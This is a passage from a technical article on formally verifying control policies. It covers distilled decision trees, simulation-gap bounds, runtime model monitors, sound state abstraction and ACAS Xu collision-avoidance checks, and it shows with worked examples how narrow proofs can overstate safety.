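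Sensor errors need a separate allowance because they can make the tree choose the wrong action. If the true position is 0.13 and the sensor reports a negative number, the tree pushes outward, and the next position is 0.343 plus the error d. With d at its full value of 0.15, that is 0.493, still inside the invariant. In this example, the sensor can therefore misread by 0.13 on top of the full error d without the position leaving the invariant.

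The bound e has to hold only for states inside the invariant. This helps with approximations such as the linear cart-pole model, which is accurate only near upright. The proof can use this model to show that the pole stays near upright without being circular, because it works by induction. If the current state is inside the invariant, the error is at most e, so the next state is inside the invariant too.

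### Where the bound comes from

The calculation with 0.15 is a proof, but the claim that a particular machine never differs from the model by more than 0.15 in a step is empirical. Engineers usually start by recording steps of the real machine as identification data. They fit f to these steps and look at the remaining differences. In conformance testing, they feed the same actions to the machine and the model and compare the resulting states.

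Both procedures give statistical estimates. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 independent steps, and none deviates from the model by more than 0.15. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 0.3 per cent of steps then have larger deviations. If the share were 0.3 per cent, a run of 200 steps would have a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one. One such step need not cause a failure, but the invariant no longer guarantees that it won't. The estimate also applies only to the conditions of the recording, not to a colder day or an older motor.

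Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, aim to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator everywhere. They sample states and actions densely over the permitted range, run both for one step from each sample, and record the difference. Then they train a small neural network whose output is at least as large as the difference at every sample.

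Points between the samples need an extra margin. If the difference can change only at a limited rate (its Lipschitz constant), it cannot grow much over the short distance from the nearest sample. The margin is the sum of such rates, including the network's own, each multiplied by the sample spacing. This gives a bound γ(x, u) for every state and action in the range. Sangeerth and Jagtap then treat γ as a limited disturbance, as the running example treats e, and design a controller that withstands it.

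A bound γ that varies from state to state is more useful than a constant one. In the running example, the invariant tolerates an error of 0.15 at x = 0.5 but 0.3 at x = 0. A simulator that is off by 0.25 near the centre and by 0.1 near the edge could pass with a variable bound and fail with a constant one.

The margin for unsampled points can be large. For a wheeled robot, one of the test systems, the network's bound at the samples was at most 0.11 along one axis. With the constants published for this robot, the formula adds a margin of about 0.2, mostly because the network's output may change quickly between samples. The guaranteed bound can therefore reach 0.31, about the same as the 0.3 the robot can move along an axis in one step.

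The theorem is proved, but it assumes that the rates are correct, and Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the simulator's rate from a finite number of samples. Such an estimate can be too low if the behaviour changes abruptly between samples, for example where a wheel starts to slip.

The 2025 paper also assumes that the simulator always responds in the same way to the same state and action. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, re-examined a controller that relied on an earlier bound of the same type, which made the same assumption. In a simulator with random effects, their TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

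Their new bound is on the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average next state. They estimate that average from repeated runs, then calculate the probability that the bound holds using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an estimated average can be far off. The calculation assumes an upper limit on the simulator's variance and needs a lot of data. If positions in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.05 and both sampling-error terms in the formula were set to 0.01, 99 per cent confidence would take 7,500 simulated steps for each sampled state-action pair.

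This is a proved statement about probabilities, but it is weaker than the robust invariant requires in two ways. First, the invariant requires a limit on every step, while this statement bounds only the average. Individual steps can exceed that bound, so their scatter must be accounted for separately. Second, the published argument establishes the probability for one state and action at a time. A run passes through many states, and the chance that the bound holds at all of them can be lower.

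Both papers assume that the simulator closely resembles reality. Their theorems relate one piece of software to another, and the difference between the simulator and the hardware must still be measured by experiment.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, check during operation whether the system fits the model, rather than trying to establish in advance that it always will. The verified properties hold for the system if it fits the model, but otherwise the proof guarantees nothing about it.

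The method starts with a proof that every run of the model is safe. A small test called a monitor then runs on the machine and checks whether the model allows the transition between two successive measured states. If the model allows it and the proof covers the earlier state, the proof covers the later state too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies this reasoning to distance rules for self-driving cars.

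For the running example, the monitor would be the inequality

|x′ − 1.1x − 0.2u| ≤ 0.15,

with measured values for x and x′. The number 0.15 comes straight from the robust proof. A monitor for the original model, with no error term, would raise an alarm at the slightest noise. A robust proof therefore makes the monitor usable, and the monitor checks the assumption behind the robust proof.

In more complicated systems it is less obvious what to test. Mitsch and Platzer derive the monitor automatically from the model with a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, which also produces a proof that the monitor is correct. In their introductory example, a controller can fill or drain a water tank by at most one litre per second. The verified model allows any inflow that cannot overfill the tank before the controller acts again. The monitor can therefore check the controller's choice before it takes effect,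 and the water level afterwards. The controller's code needs no proof, because the monitor checks each of its decisions.

An alarm helps only if the system can still be kept in the safe set. With the constant push of 0.16, a run from 0.5 lands at 0.51 instead of the predicted 0.35. This deviation exceeds 0.15, so the monitor raises the alarm after one step, 18 steps before the position leaves the safe set. But the ordinary motor cannot bring the position back, because 0.51 is beyond the balance point of 0.4. An emergency brake with a push of 0.3 could, since it would bring the next position down to 0.421. If the deviation were more than 0.65, a single step from 0.5 would already end outside the safe set, and the alarm would come too late for a brake to prevent it.

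Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee for the emergency action accordingly assumes a limit on how far the real dynamics can deviate from the model. They add that no guarantee is possible if the deviation can be arbitrarily large. The limit can be much looser than 0.15, however. Without one, the monitor can still detect deviations at the moments of measurement but not between them, and a discrete-time proof has the same weakness.

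A successful check is a proof about the step that has just happened, provided the measurements are right, but it doesn't predict the next step. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. It also makes explicit that a monitor detects a change in the physics from its effects, so the emergency action would have had to start earlier, when the deviation began, to guarantee recovery.

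In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine. They used three theorem provers, one of them partly to check another, and tried the resulting controller and monitors on commercially available robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as the model describes, which the monitors check during the run.

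## When does a proof about simplified states hold for the real ones?

A proof can use the correct dynamics and still reach a false conclusion, because most proofs also simplify the states. A position on a line has infinitely many values, so a verifier that works with a finite table needs a smaller description, called a state abstraction, such as a grid, a few yes-or-no conditions or a short list of features.

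The running example shows how an abstraction can fail. Suppose the motor delivers only a fifth of its rated push, which has the same effect as the outward push of 0.16 in the section on the dynamics model. The engineers know about the weak motor, and their equations are exact:

- if x ≥ 0, then x′ = 1.1x − 0.04;
- if x < 0, then x′ = 1.1x + 0.04.

A run that starts at 0.5 moves slowly outward and leaves the safe set at step 19. Suppose the verifier keeps positions on a grid with spacing 0.1 and rounds each next position to the nearest grid point.

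| Position | Exact next position | Next position on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

The negative positions mirror these. Every grid point in the start set stays where it is, so the system is safe forever on the grid. In the first step from 0.5, rounding discards a movement of 0.01, so the next step starts from 0.5 again. On the machine these small movements add up, and the position goes through 0.51, 0.521, 0.533 and 0.546 to 0.561. The fifth step therefore takes the machine from a position that rounds to 0.5 to one that rounds to 0.6, and the grid contains no such move.

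A finer grid reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a step of 0.01, the run from 0.5 no longer gets stuck, because 0.51 is now a grid point. But the run from 0.44 still gets stuck, because it moves to 0.444 and rounds back to 0.44, while the real run from 0.44 leaves the safe set at step 29.

### Which conclusions carry down

An abstraction is sound if every real transition has a counterpart in the simplified system. Write α(s) for the simplified state that stands for the real state s. Three conditions must hold:

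- if s is a start state, α(s) is a start state of the simplified system;
- if the closed loop moves from s to s′, the simplified system has a transition from α(s) to α(s′);
- if s is unsafe, the simplified system counts α(s) as unsafe.

By the first two conditions, replacing each state in a real run with its simplified version gives a run of the simplified system. By the third, if the real run ever becomes unsafe, the simplified run does too. So if no run of the simplified system is ever unsafe, no real run is either. The rounded grid breaks the second condition at the move from 0.546 to 0.561.

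Letting each grid point stand for an interval fixes this. The point 0.5 represents all positions from 0.45 up to 0.55, and the weak motor moves this interval to [0.455, 0.565]. The result overlaps the intervals of both 0.5 and 0.6, so the simplified system needs transitions to both. In the same way, 0.6 leads to 0.7, and so on up to 1.0, whose interval contains unsafe positions. The verifier finds this path and correctly fails to prove safety. With the motor at full strength, the interval around 0.5 moves to [0.295, 0.405], no path leads outward, and the proof succeeds.

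The intervals also produce false alarms. A run that starts at exactly 0.4 with the weak motor never moves, because 1.1 × 0.4 − 0.04 is 0.4. But the interval from 0.35 to 0.45 moves to [0.345, 0.455], which overlaps the interval containing 0.5, so the simplified system has a path from 0.4 to the outside. The verifier can't prove that starting at 0.4 is safe, although it is.

If the target is a goal instead of a danger, the same path leads to a false proof. Suppose there is a charging dock at 0.9 and an engineer wants to show that some run from 0.4 reaches it. The simplified system contains such a run, which joins a step possible from 0.449 to a step possible from 0.546. No real run from 0.4 visits either position, and none reaches the dock.

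A sound abstraction contains every real run and possibly extra ones, so any property that holds for all of its runs also holds for all real runs. König and colleagues proved such a property for mountain-car, that every run reaches the goal within 200 steps. If a proof shows only that some run has a property, that run may be one of the extras. Proving that a goal is reachable therefore requires a different abstraction, one that keeps a transition only if every real state in the interval makes it. With the weak motor, some positions around 0.5 stay in the interval and others leave it, so this abstraction would keep neither transition there.

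### Conditions instead of cells

Grids grow quickly with the number of state variables. With 21 points per variable, the four variables of cart-pole give 194,481 combinations. Predicate abstraction avoids this by describing each state only by whether it satisfies each of a few conditions, called predicates.

For the weak motor with the smaller start set [−0.3, 0.3], the single predicate "the position is in [−1, 1]" gives two simplified states, inside and outside. Since a position of 1 moves to 1.06, there is a transition from inside to outside, and the verifier finds an unsafe path. The path is spurious, because no run from the start set gets near 1. The verifier then adds a predicate, for example "the position is in [−0.35, 0.35]". Positions in this interval stay in it, since they move to at most 0.345. The system now has three simplified states, and no path from the start set leads to the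 unsafe one. Repeatedly adding predicates to rule out spurious paths is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It stops when the verifier finds a proof or a path that a real run can follow.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to policies made of many trees. In a tree ensemble, each action has its own group of trees, each tree contributes a number, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. The abstraction includes only transitions that the policy would cause. For each action and pair of simplified states A and B, a solver checks whether any real state in A makes the ensemble choose that action and can then move into B. If there is none, the transition is left out. If the solver wrongly reported that there was none, the abstraction would be unsound in the same way as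 it was with rounding.

The solver, Veritas, is specialised for tree ensembles, but it accepts only conditions that confine a variable to a range. Jain and colleagues also need conditions that link variables, such as y − x = 3, which they express as extra trees. For each combination of values that violates the condition, such as x = 1 and y = 3, they add a tree that outputs a penalty at that combination and zero elsewhere. The penalty is large enough to prevent the action from being chosen there. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but this is manageable because most conditions involve only a few.

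The ensembles were distilled from neural networks and tested on four kinds of task. In Blocksworld, the policy stacks blocks, and in Transport, it delivers packages by truck. Beluga is based on a logistics problem at Airbus, where aircraft parts arrive in one order and the factory needs them in another. The policy must never fill every storage rack. In Turtlebot, a robot of the same name must not drive into a wall K steps away.

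Each verification was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. An ensemble was almost always faster to verify than its teacher network, often by orders of magnitude, and some ensembles took seconds when the teacher's verification ran out of time. Fidelity was close to 1 except on Beluga, where good ensembles were sometimes hard to learn. Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and the optimiser Gurobi on the same queries, except on the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. The new method outperformed the general-purpose algorithms in the model checker nuXmv on about half of the benchmarks, and nuXmv ran out of time or memory on every Turtlebot problem. On Beluga and one version of Transport, the two performed roughly equally, except that some nuXmv algorithms did better when the policy could choose only actions possible in the current state.

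The Turtlebot robot measures its distance to obstacles with a laser, and the readings change non-linearly as it turns and moves. Jain and colleagues simplified this by replacing the exact change with a range of possible outcomes that includes the true one. A proof for this wider model therefore also holds for the robot's real environment, but an unsafe path found in the model may be impossible in the real environment.

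One of the two Turtlebot teachers was known to be unsafe. All the ensembles distilled from it were safe, because they turn in the last step before the wall, where the teacher drives into it. Jain and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the ensembles for acting differently from the teacher.

### A finite model learned from runs

The methods so far derive the simplified system from known equations. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) instead learns it from recorded runs of the teacher, without equations. A neural network called the encoder translates each real state into a code of 9 to 16 bits, which gives at most 65,536 simplified states. Training also produces the transition probabilities between codes, the rewards, and the distilled policy, which chooses an action for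 each code. This policy can run in the real environment, with the encoder translating each state before the policy acts, and a model checker such as Storm can analyse it in the finite simplified system.

Some bits of the code are reserved for labels such as "failed", so a failed state never shares a code with a state that hasn't failed. This satisfies the third soundness condition. The second can't be confirmed, because a finite number of recorded steps can't show that the model contains every possible transition. Delgrange and colleagues instead measure the average difference between the model's transitions and the real ones, which they call the transition loss. It ranges from 0, if both give every next code the same probability, to 1, if they have no possible next codes in common.

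For example, the run from 0.5 with the weak motor passes through five positions that round to 0.5. Four of the five steps from these positions end at 0.5 again, and the fifth ends at 0.6. A model trained to make the recorded steps as likely as possible would stay at 0.5 with probability 4/5 and move to 0.6 with probability 1/5. Unlike the rounded grid, it includes the escape. But it gives the actual next code a probability of 4/5 four times and 1/5 once, so its average loss is 0.32. The rounded grid always predicts 0.5 and is wrong once in five steps, so its average loss is 0.2. The model that misses the danger can therefore have the lower average loss.

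From the transition loss L, Delgrange and colleagues derive a guarantee based on bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action leads from both, with equal probabilities, to the same groups of bisimilar states. Someone who sees only labels and actions could never tell them apart. The bisimulation distance turns this into a matter of degree, and it is zero only for bisimilar states. On average over the states that the distilled policy visits, the distance between a real state and its code is at most

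γL / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes a failure after t steps count γᵗ instead of 1. The same bound applies to the difference between the model's discounted probability of failure and the real one. So if the model checker finds a failure probability of 0.01 and the bound is 0.02, the real probability is at most 0.03 on average.

The measured losses are far too large to give a useful bound at γ = 0.99, a common choice. In most of the experiments, which covered cart-pole, mountain-car and three other control tasks, the transition loss ended up between 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying a loss of 0.2 by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 here, gives a bound of 19.8. This rules out nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A bound of 0.02 would need a loss of about 0.0002, a thousand times smaller. Lowering γ to 0.5 reduces that factor to 1, but then a failure ten steps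 ahead counts for only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

The measured loss can overstate the real one. If a fair coin toss decides the next state and the model has the probabilities exactly right, the measured loss is still 0.5, because the model gives each actual outcome a probability of one half. Randomness can't explain a high measured loss in tasks like cart-pole, where the state and action determine the next state.

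Estimating the loss takes ln(4/δ) / (2ε²) steps, where ε is the permitted error of the estimate and δ is the probability of exceeding it. This number doesn't depend on the size of the state space. With the paper's values, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, it is about 33,400. Checking a loss of 0.0002 would require a much smaller ε, and ε = 0.0001 would take about 334 million steps.

An average can also hide errors in rare states. For two states that share a code, the bound on their distance contains the factor 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of time the policy spends in each. If each share is a thousandth, the factor is 2,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare states, and failures can be confined to such states, as with the cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million start states.

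Delgrange and colleagues write that all of these guarantees are "only valid for" the distilled policy. This is because the loss is an average over the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment, with the actions it takes there. The original network may visit other states, where nobody has compared the model with reality. The bound doesn't extend to the original network, even though the two policies earned about the same reward.

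The 2021 model was hard to train because its encoder tended to give all states the same code. On cart-pole, one version used only two codes. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces the training objective with one that directly includes the quantities from the bounds. With the new objective, training was up to ten times faster and the models were generally more accurate. The guarantee still holds for the real environment only while the distilled policy controls it.

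### From images to a list of numbers

VIPER's Atari Pong tree depends on software that turns the screen image into a short list of numbers. Bastani and colleagues call the list seven-dimensional but name eight quantities: four for the ball's position and velocity, plus the paddle's position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems because, as they correctly note, most verification needs a dynamics model in such quantities anyway. A proof about the tree still starts from the list, so it doesn't cover errors in the software. If the software puts the ball in the wrong place, the tree can choose the right action for the reported position and the wrong one for the real position.

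The robustness result for the tree allows for some extraction error. At the five states that Bastani and colleagues examined, the tree's action stayed the same as long as every quantity shifted by less than a limit, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 units across the states. Software whose errors are all below 0.5 would therefore not change the action at these states.

This is stricter than it seems if the software calculates speeds by subtracting successive positions. An error of up to δ in each position can cause an error of 2δ in the speed, 4δ in the acceleration and 8δ in the jerk. Keeping the error in the jerk within 0.5 then requires positions accurate to a sixteenth of a unit. In the running example, a sensor error of 0.13 did no harm, but that calculation relied on a known limit on the error. For software that reads images, such a limit usually comes from tests on sample images, and a hidden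 ball can cause an error larger than any in the sample.

The list also leaves out the opponent's paddle, which doesn't matter for a single decision because the tree never uses it. But a sound model for a proof about whole games would have to include every return an opponent could make from any position.

### Rounding inside the computer

Numbers in a computer also lie on a grid, but a much finer one. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000003 apart. This spacing usually makes no difference, but it can with the weak motor. In exact arithmetic, [−0.4, 0.4] is an inductive invariant, and Z3 would confirm this, but the theorem can fail in a simulator. The calculation at 0.4 may come out too large by 10⁻¹⁶. This error then grows by a tenth each step and pushes the position out of the safe set after about 380 steps.

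The outward rounding that König and colleagues use guards against this. For [−0.4, 0.4], the upper bound would come out slightly above 0.4, so their method would not yield a proof. The invariant [−0.5, 0.5] with the motor at full strength has a margin of 0.15, so rounding doesn't affect it. Outward rounding covers a simulator's own errors only if the simulator performs the same operations in the same order, with at least the same precision.

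The tree's thresholds need the same care. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If a controller stores the threshold in 32 bits and the position in 64, a position of 0.1 fails the test "at least 0.1", and the controller takes a different branch from the tree in the proof. The proof can cover both the exact and the rounded threshold if the verifier allows either action within a narrow band around every threshold. In the running example with the full motor, the proof still succeeds with a band of 0.001 around zero, because both pushes lead to positions within 0.2011 of zero. If a proof succeeds without the band and fails with it, the system's safety may depend on how the computer rounds.

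## Do the properties that were checked amount to safe behaviour?

Even with correct dynamics and a sound abstraction, a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. For a "stay safe" property, the writer has to choose which states are forbidden, where the runs start and how long they last. The running example with the weak motor (a push of 0.04 instead of 0.2) shows how much the result depends on these choices. The tree, motor and equations are the same in every row.

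| Forbidden positions | Start set | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 10 | Safe: no run gets past 0.66 |
| Outside [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 20 | Unsafe: the run from 0.5 leaves at step 19 |
| Outside [−1, 1] | [−0.4, 0.4] | Unlimited | Safe |
| Outside [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 | Unsafe: 0.5 moves to 0.51 |

All four results are correct, but an engineer who quotes only the top row omits that the machine can fail within 20 steps.

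### Ten steps and two hundred

Bastani and colleagues also used a horizon of ten steps for cart-pole. They stated the property for all future steps, then limited it to the first ten so that the solver would receive a finite formula. A step in the standard cart-pole simulator lasts 0.02 seconds, so ten steps take 0.2 seconds.

A controller doesn't have to be good to last ten steps. Under a linear approximation of the simulator's equations, one that ignores the pole and alternates between pushing left and right leaves it leaning by only 0.107 radians after ten steps, even from the worst start in the usual start set. König and colleagues set the limit at 0.2094, so this controller would pass a ten-step check, but it drops the pole at about step 20.

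König and colleagues tested VIPER's trees over a longer horizon. They distilled 21 trees, with leaf limits from 2 to 128, and tried to prove that each keeps the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. They could not prove it for any tree. Because set propagation can raise false alarms, they also simulated runs from 100 million sampled start states, and found real failures for 20 of the 21 trees.

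König and colleagues picked three of these trees, along with three from SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly on reward without a teacher. All six averaged at least 490 out of 500 points and passed a ten-step check. None passed at 200 steps, and for one of them the proof covered only 27 steps.

In cart-pole, a policy earns one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the reward already reflects both kinds of failure. But rare failures barely change the average reward. One VIPER tree, for example, failed from 12 of the 100 million sampled starts.

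Testing alone would take about 25 million runs without a failure to exclude that tree's failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. That many runs are feasible in a simulator, but a real cart, at four seconds per run, would need more than three years without a break.

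The remaining VIPER tree has neither a 200-step proof nor a known failure. If 100 million random starts produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3 in 100 million with 95 per cent confidence. A rate that low would be good enough for many machines, although the test wouldn't be a proof.

The 200-step horizon is a convention. It is the episode limit of an older version of the cart-pole benchmark, while the trees' scores come from a version that runs for 500 steps. The difference mattered when König and colleagues used counterexamples to repair their own cart-pole trees. The average number of proven steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423.

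They think this is probably because the training episodes ended at step 200, so training did not reward a tree for keeping the pole up after that. The median score was still 492, so a minority of the runs account for most of the loss. It is also not known whether the repaired trees last for 200 steps, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs.

In mountain-car, the property requires the car to reach the top within 200 steps, while the standard task allows 999. A shorter horizon makes a goal property like this one stronger, whereas it makes a "stay safe" property weaker. The 53 of 60 repair runs that ended with a proof therefore established more than the task requires. The average score over all runs rose from 84 to 92.

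### Staying up, settling down and getting there

A policy can stay safe without ever coming to rest, like the cart-pole network and tree that had a perfect reward but were not stable. The running example does the same, even with the motor at full strength. From 0 the position moves to −0.2, then to −0.02, 0.178, −0.004 and 0.195. It stays within [−0.2, 0.2] but never settles, because the tree always pushes by 0.2 in one direction or the other.

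The unstable cart-pole policies also had only two actions, push left and push right. In the standard simulator, a single push changes the pole's angular speed by about 0.29 radians per second, so no policy with these two actions can hold the pole still. Better training alone would therefore probably not have made the original tree stable. The tree that Bastani and colleagues proved stable could apply any force within a range, and its leaves contained linear formulas instead of fixed actions.

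Constant jitter may be harmless in a toy but unacceptable in a machine that carries a passenger or wears out its motor, so whether stability should be checked depends on what the machine is for. In another experiment, Bastani and colleagues trained a cart to travel to the right while balancing its pole. They point out that stability doesn't apply there because the cart is always moving. The ten-step property for this cart concerns only the pole's angle, so a cart that balanced its pole while rolling to the left would also satisfy it.

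The stability theorem has no time limit, but it covers only 13 per cent of the ten-step theorem's box of starting states, because it allows 0.03 instead of 0.05 in each of the four variables.

The general method behind the stability proof also has a gap. Bastani and colleagues compute a region in which one leaf's linear formula brings the system to rest, then keep the part of it that lies inside that leaf's box. A run that starts in this part can still leave the box, and another leaf's formula then takes over. The argument works if the entire region fits inside the box, because then no run that starts in the region leaves the box. This may well be true of their three-node tree, but it needs a separate check.

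### Robustness at a single state

Some properties, such as robustness in Atari Pong, concern only one decision. The robustness radius of a state is how far its numbers can shift without changing the policy's action. For a decision tree, this is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action. At five randomly chosen Pong states, the radius ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

The radius measures how far the state must move before the tree's action changes, not whether the current action is right. A tree that never moves the paddle has an infinite radius at every state, and it would lose. In the running example at full strength, the good tree switches its push at 0, so its radius at 0.35 is 0.35. Moving the threshold to 0.8 raises that radius to 0.45, but the position then goes from 0.35 through 0.585, 0.844 and 0.728 to 1.001, which is outside the safe set.

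A small radius is not necessarily a defect. At 0.01 the good tree has a radius of only 0.01, but either push leaves the position well inside the safe set. Any tree that uses more than one action has a radius close to zero at states next to the thresholds where the action changes.

Robustness is more informative at states where the policy's action is known to be right and a different action would lose the game. Five random states might not include any like this. Even if they did, the result would cover only five decisions, and a game of Pong involves many more.

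### Aircraft that pass their checks and still collide

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a well-known example of the difference between single decisions and whole runs. Once a second, it advises a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its developers first computed the advice as a table of more than two gigabytes. Because certified aircraft hardware has little memory, researchers then used the table as the teacher for 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than three megabytes.

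In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each property is a condition on the network's output that must hold for all inputs in a certain range. Some apply to many networks, so there were 171 checks in total. Of these, 130 ended with a proof, 36 with a counterexample and 5 without an answer.

Almost all the counterexamples concerned one property, which states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed for 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The error was therefore in the property rather than the networks. The only other counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining.

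The properties that held are weaker than they sound. One of them states that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It held for all 42 networks tested. But it covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft, so they approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. They will meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet at the same altitude, so if the two aircraft are already at the same altitude, no advice can prevent one.

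Katz and colleagues wrote that they still had to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made the task as easy as possible for the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Bak and Tran's method works backwards from every possible near-collision, divided into about 1.27 million cases, and calculates which states could have led there one second earlier. It keeps the states in which the network would have given the required advice, and repeats the step until it runs out of states or reaches a distance of ten nautical miles, where the system switches on. To make this feasible, they round the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so they only need to run the network on a finite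 list of inputs. They do not round the aircraft's movement.

Within a minute, the search found collisions in the system with rounding. Replaying them with the original, unrounded networks also produced collisions. In one case, the aircraft was flying away from the intruder's path until the system's advice turned it back into the intruder's way. In another, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which is the same direction but a very different input for the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

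Simulation had not ruled out these failures. The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With changing altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulations also missed high-speed collisions. In the same-altitude simulations, the aircraft was never faster than 452 feet per second when it collided, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

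Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounding is safe against intruders flying at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second, as long as the aircraft itself flies at between 1,000 and 1,200. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It doesn't apply to the original networks without rounding, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to install the rounding as well.

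The proof also checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks, because crossing it takes half a second. The proof covers starts at every position, so it would probably catch most of these encounters from a slightly different start, but this isn't guaranteed.

Methods for verifying single decisions are still the most developed. Only three of the methods compared in the survey by Marzari and colleagues deal with more than one step, and multi-step methods have no standard benchmarks. Their example of a single-decision property is that a robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A robot could satisfy this property and still turn into a wall on its left, or spin on the spot forever.

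Checks of single decisions can establish safety over whole runs if together they prove an inductive invariant, as in the running example. The ACAS Xu properties don't establish one, because none of them shows that the next state will also be one from which the aircraft can avoid a collision.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this idea to aircraft that avoid each other by climbing or descending. It relies on a proof, made without any network, of which actions are safe in which states. It then only has to check that the network always chooses one of those actions, which doesn't require following the aircraft's movement over many steps. The paper describes the usual aim as safety for unlimited time from the whole controllable region, meaning every state from which some controller could keep the system safe. Because of approximation errors,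 earlier closed-loop methods either leave out part of this region or permit actions that lead out of it.

### What a good list of properties contains

A proof of a narrow property is still a valid proof. The ten-step proof rules out the tree dropping the pole in the first fifth of a second. Bastani and colleagues called the cart-pole property a toy example and suggested an invariant as future work. Katz and colleagues found a real discrepancy that the developers could fix. None of these researchers claimed to have proved general safety, but shortening "verified for ten steps" to "verified" can suggest that they did.

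A narrow theorem can also be close to a much broader one. If the ten-step proof had also shown that the state at step ten is always back in the start set, its guarantee would apply again to every following ten steps and so hold forever, as the 40-step guarantee does in the toy Pong proof. The run from 0.5 with the weak motor would fail this stricter check, because after ten steps it is at 0.66, outside the start set.

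For a cart that has to balance a pole while travelling to the right, a reasonable list of properties would contain:

- the forbidden states, including the ends of the track as well as the angle of the pole;
- the job itself, for example a minimum distance travelled within a given time, because a policy can often obey every prohibition by doing nothing useful;
- a start set with every state in which someone might switch the controller on, including after a nudge;
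- an unlimited horizon, or one that is longer than the longest planned use;
- safety between control steps as well as at them;
- the largest sensor error that the closed loop has to tolerate, which is more useful than the robustness radius at a few states.

A list of properties can be tested by running the checks on controllers known to be bad. If a bad controller passes every check, a property is missing. The controller that alternates left and right passes a ten-step safety check, and the tree that never moves its paddle passes any robustness check, so neither check is enough on its own. The test finds a gap only if someone thinks of a bad controller that exposes it, and few people would have thought of one that turns an aircraft back towards an intruder it has already avoided.

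Changes to the list of properties need a written reason. Katz and colleagues had one when they accepted the behaviour that violated their property about distant intruders. Without one, readers can't distinguish a justified decision to drop a failed property from giving up on safety.

Sometimes no controller can satisfy the obvious property. With the weak motor, at position 0.5 the drift is 0.05 outward per step and the motor can push back by only 0.04, so no policy can keep every run that starts in [−0.5, 0.5] safe. Likewise, no advice can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder that is trying to hit it. The engineer then has to restrict the start set or the intruder's behaviour, or accept some probability of failure.

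The usual measure for collision avoidance compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. One could instead require that following the advice avoids the intruder whenever flying straight on would. The case in which the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path would violate this property.

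## Why does the proof not carry over to the neural network?

In the general form of the theorem, the next state is f(sₜ, π(sₜ)), where π is the tree. A theorem about the teacher network would replace the tree with the network, so its proof would have to use the network's actions. In the running example with the motor at full strength, the proof relies on the tree pushing left at every position from 0 to 0.5 and right at every position from −0.5 up to 0. Both facts follow directly from the tree's single test, but nobody has established them for the network.

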